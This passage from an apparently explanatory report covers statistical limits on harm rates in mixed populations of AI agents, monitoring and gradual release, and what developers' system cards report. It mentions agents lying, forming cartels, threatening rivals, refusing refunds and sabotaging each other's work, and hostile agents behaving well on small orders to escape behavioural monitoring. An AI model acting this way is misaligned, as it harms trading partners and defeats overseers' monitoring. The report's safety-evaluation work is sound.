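or about 0.3 per cent. But if type B makes up 10 per cent of the marketplace, only about ten of these negotiations are between two type B agents. With ten clean negotiations instead of 1,000, the upper limit is 26 per cent.

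If type B grew to half the marketplace, a 26 per cent failure rate in these pairs would by itself produce a harm rate of 6.5 per cent, more than 20 times the limit that the whole trial seemed to establish. A test report should therefore give the number of encounters for each pair of types as well as the total.

Lowering the limit for type B pairs to 1 per cent requires about 300 clean negotiations between type B agents. If the operator pairs agents at random instead of deliberately pairing type B agents with each other, the trial needs about 30,000 negotiations in total.

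These calculations treat every negotiation as independent. If the 1,000 negotiations came from 20 simulated marketplaces, and overspending tends to spread through a whole marketplace once it starts, the trial provides closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000. The upper limit is then 14 per cent of marketplaces.

Real conditions may also be harsher than the simulation. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the real setting is complex. If the simulation had no failures, any multiple of the observed rate is still zero, so the factor should apply to the upper limit on the failure rate. A factor of three would raise a limit of 0.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The factor is a matter of judgement, and a report should state it.

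To test for rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend creating difficult conditions rather than repeating ordinary runs many times. For example, the operator could lower a company's limit in the middle of every negotiation. A failure under such conditions shows that the harm can happen, but the operator needs other data to estimate how often it does.

### Finding out which agents are present

A safety claim that covers populations with up to 30 per cent type B agents is useful only if somebody can tell when the share passes 30 per cent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent in a market, including those created by other agents, a unique cryptographic identifier tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The operator could then count the agents and trace each one to a company.

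But the company could change the model behind an identifier overnight, so the register would have to include each agent's model, version and instructions. The operator would have to inspect the agents or trust their owners to report changes. Even a perfect register of these details can miss differences in behavior, such as those between the cheats and the whistleblowers in the mathematics competition.

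The operator can instead classify agents by their behaviour, for example by counting any agent that haggles for more than a day as type B. Errors in classification distort the count, especially for a rare type. If type B makes up 2 per cent of the marketplace, and the rule catches 90 per cent of type B agents but also 5 per cent of type A agents, it will label 6.7 per cent of the marketplace as type B. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

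(6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

The correction fails when a new type arrives, because the rule will count it as A or B. Hostile agents are also a problem in marketplaces that anyone can join. Reid and colleagues warn that it takes several interactions to judge an agent by its behaviour, and that a hostile agent can easily manipulate the evidence. Such an agent might settle small orders quickly and start haggling only when a large one arrives.

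Change detection flags unusual results without identifying the agents responsible. Suppose the marketplace handles 1,000 orders a day, of which five normally exceed their limits. An alarm that sounds when 12 or more orders exceed their limits in a day would give a false warning about twice a year. If the normal number doubled to ten a day, the alarm would sound after three or four days on average, but if it rose only to six, the alarm would take about 50 days. It would also miss a change in the mix that had not yet caused harm. Tracking the length of negotiations should give an earlier warning, because long negotiations come before the overspending.

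A company that sees only its own agents' orders may not notice a change across the marketplace. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend shared monitoring that combines data from all the companies involved.

### Releasing a new type gradually

In 2025, Reid and colleagues recommended testing agents in stages: simple simulations, realistic but isolated tests, a small pilot, and then full release with monitoring. An operator can also limit a new type's share of the population. Suppose negotiations between two type B agents lead to overspending 20 per cent of the time and other negotiations never do. If the operator holds type B to 5 per cent of the population for two weeks, about 35 of the 14,000 negotiations will be between two type B agents, and about seven of those will lead to overspending. At 30 per cent, about 252 negotiations would lead to overspending.

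Seven cases are enough to reveal the problem, but only if the operator examines type B pairs separately. The seven cases make up 0.05 per cent of all negotiations, far below the 1 per cent limit. At 30 per cent type B, the overall rate would be 1.8 per cent. An operator who looked only at the overall rate could approve every increase in type B's share until the marketplace was over the limit.

Reid and colleagues note that people often supervise pilot deployments more closely than full ones, which can hide problems between agents. If harm begins only above a tipping point, a small pilot won't reveal it, and withdrawing the new agents afterwards may not restore the old behaviour.

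Other measures can limit the damage when a problem gets through. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before orders become final, so companies can cancel mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that first slow down particular agents or raise their costs, and pause almost the whole market if necessary.

### Testing agents or testing populations

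Some researchers doubt that simulated populations are the right thing to test. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings. It proposes measuring agents' properties and finding out how those properties affect the results when agents interact.

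The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a November 2025 essay, explains the objections to game-like tests in more detail. Simple games are too unlike real deployments, but in complicated ones it is hard to distinguish willingness to co-operate from general reasoning ability. Models have probably seen the famous games in their training data, and their choices can change with the wording. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Finally, some agents may co-operate only because they are bad at pursuing their own goals, in which case their good conduct would not be evidence that more capable successors will behave well.

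Researchers can test a single property, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments when doing so leaves it worse off, in many tasks. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies whether agents help one another when they are instructed to and lose nothing by it. An agent that fails to help under these conditions can't be sensibly putting its own interests ahead of the group's.

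The best argument for this approach is that some properties should hold even with partners that nobody has built yet. If a purchasing agent always checks its current limit immediately before committing to a deal, it doesn't matter whether its partner haggles for minutes or days. Testing whether the agent reliably does this would take less work than running 240 marketplace simulations, and the result would apply to more mixes.

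Tomašev and colleagues argue that the harmful behaviour of a group may not be predictable from the known properties of its members. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates this. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second and quickly flooded it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing the same might have caused no trouble, so the harm depends on how many agents do it and on the system's capacity.

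In extreme cases, such as the unsafe pairs that Franco and Gershenson constructed, no amount of testing each agent separately would reveal the danger.

Tomašev and colleagues propose *sandbox economies*, markets kept separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with controls on everything that enters or leaves. They acknowledge that complete separation makes the market less realistic, while every connection to the outside creates a way for harm to spread. They conclude that designers need to build and compare prototypes, starting with narrow uses.

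The two approaches are largely compatible. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* includes "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents. The response curves described earlier are an example. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts simulations for checking predictions based on agents' properties, though not as the main form of evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to meet basic safety standards, such as resistance to attack and reliable shutdown, before it enters a market.

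Researchers should choose which test to run first based on the kind of harm. When an agent can prevent the harm by its own conduct, as with the spending limit, a test of that conduct is the best evidence. When the harm comes from the combined actions of many agents, as with the flooded system, only a test with many agents can measure it. Even then, researchers should first write down the result they predict from the agents' known properties. A wrong prediction would show that they had missed a property or misunderstood how the agents interact.

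### What developers and governments report

Developers publish *system cards* that describe how they tested a new model. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that, apart from some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the Claude Opus 5 card, these contained only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. He does not list the cards he examined, and there is at least one more example. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a multi-agent score of 86.57 per cent on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information on the web, compared with 83.73 per cent for the best single-agent setup. This score measures how well agents work together, but not whether they cause harm.

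According to Anderson, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Vending-Bench Arena test. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. A test result for one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

Anthropic reports more of the details that a claim about a population needs in its experiments on groups of agents. In one experiment, three copies of the same model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one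 agent forcing out the others or were never settled.

The model, group size and number of episodes are clear, but the agents in each group all ran the same model. The results therefore don't establish whether two Mythos 5 agents would still reach a truce if the third agent were Opus 4.6. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than those in its experiments, partly because other companies will have built some of them.

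In the Australian report, Reid and colleagues point out that no company can evaluate a shared marketplace alone, because it can't inspect its rivals' agents or copy them into a test. They recommend that companies agree to mandatory joint tests in a shared environment. Where this isn't possible, a company can build plausible partner agents itself, for example from other copies of its own agent, though they accept that such a test is less valid than a joint one.

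We know of no published safety claim that gives a rate of harm, the mix of agents used to measure it and the range of mixes it covers. Anderson's remarks are about system cards, so they do not cover what the UK AI Security Institute, the US standards agency NIST and the European Union require or report about the populations used in tests.
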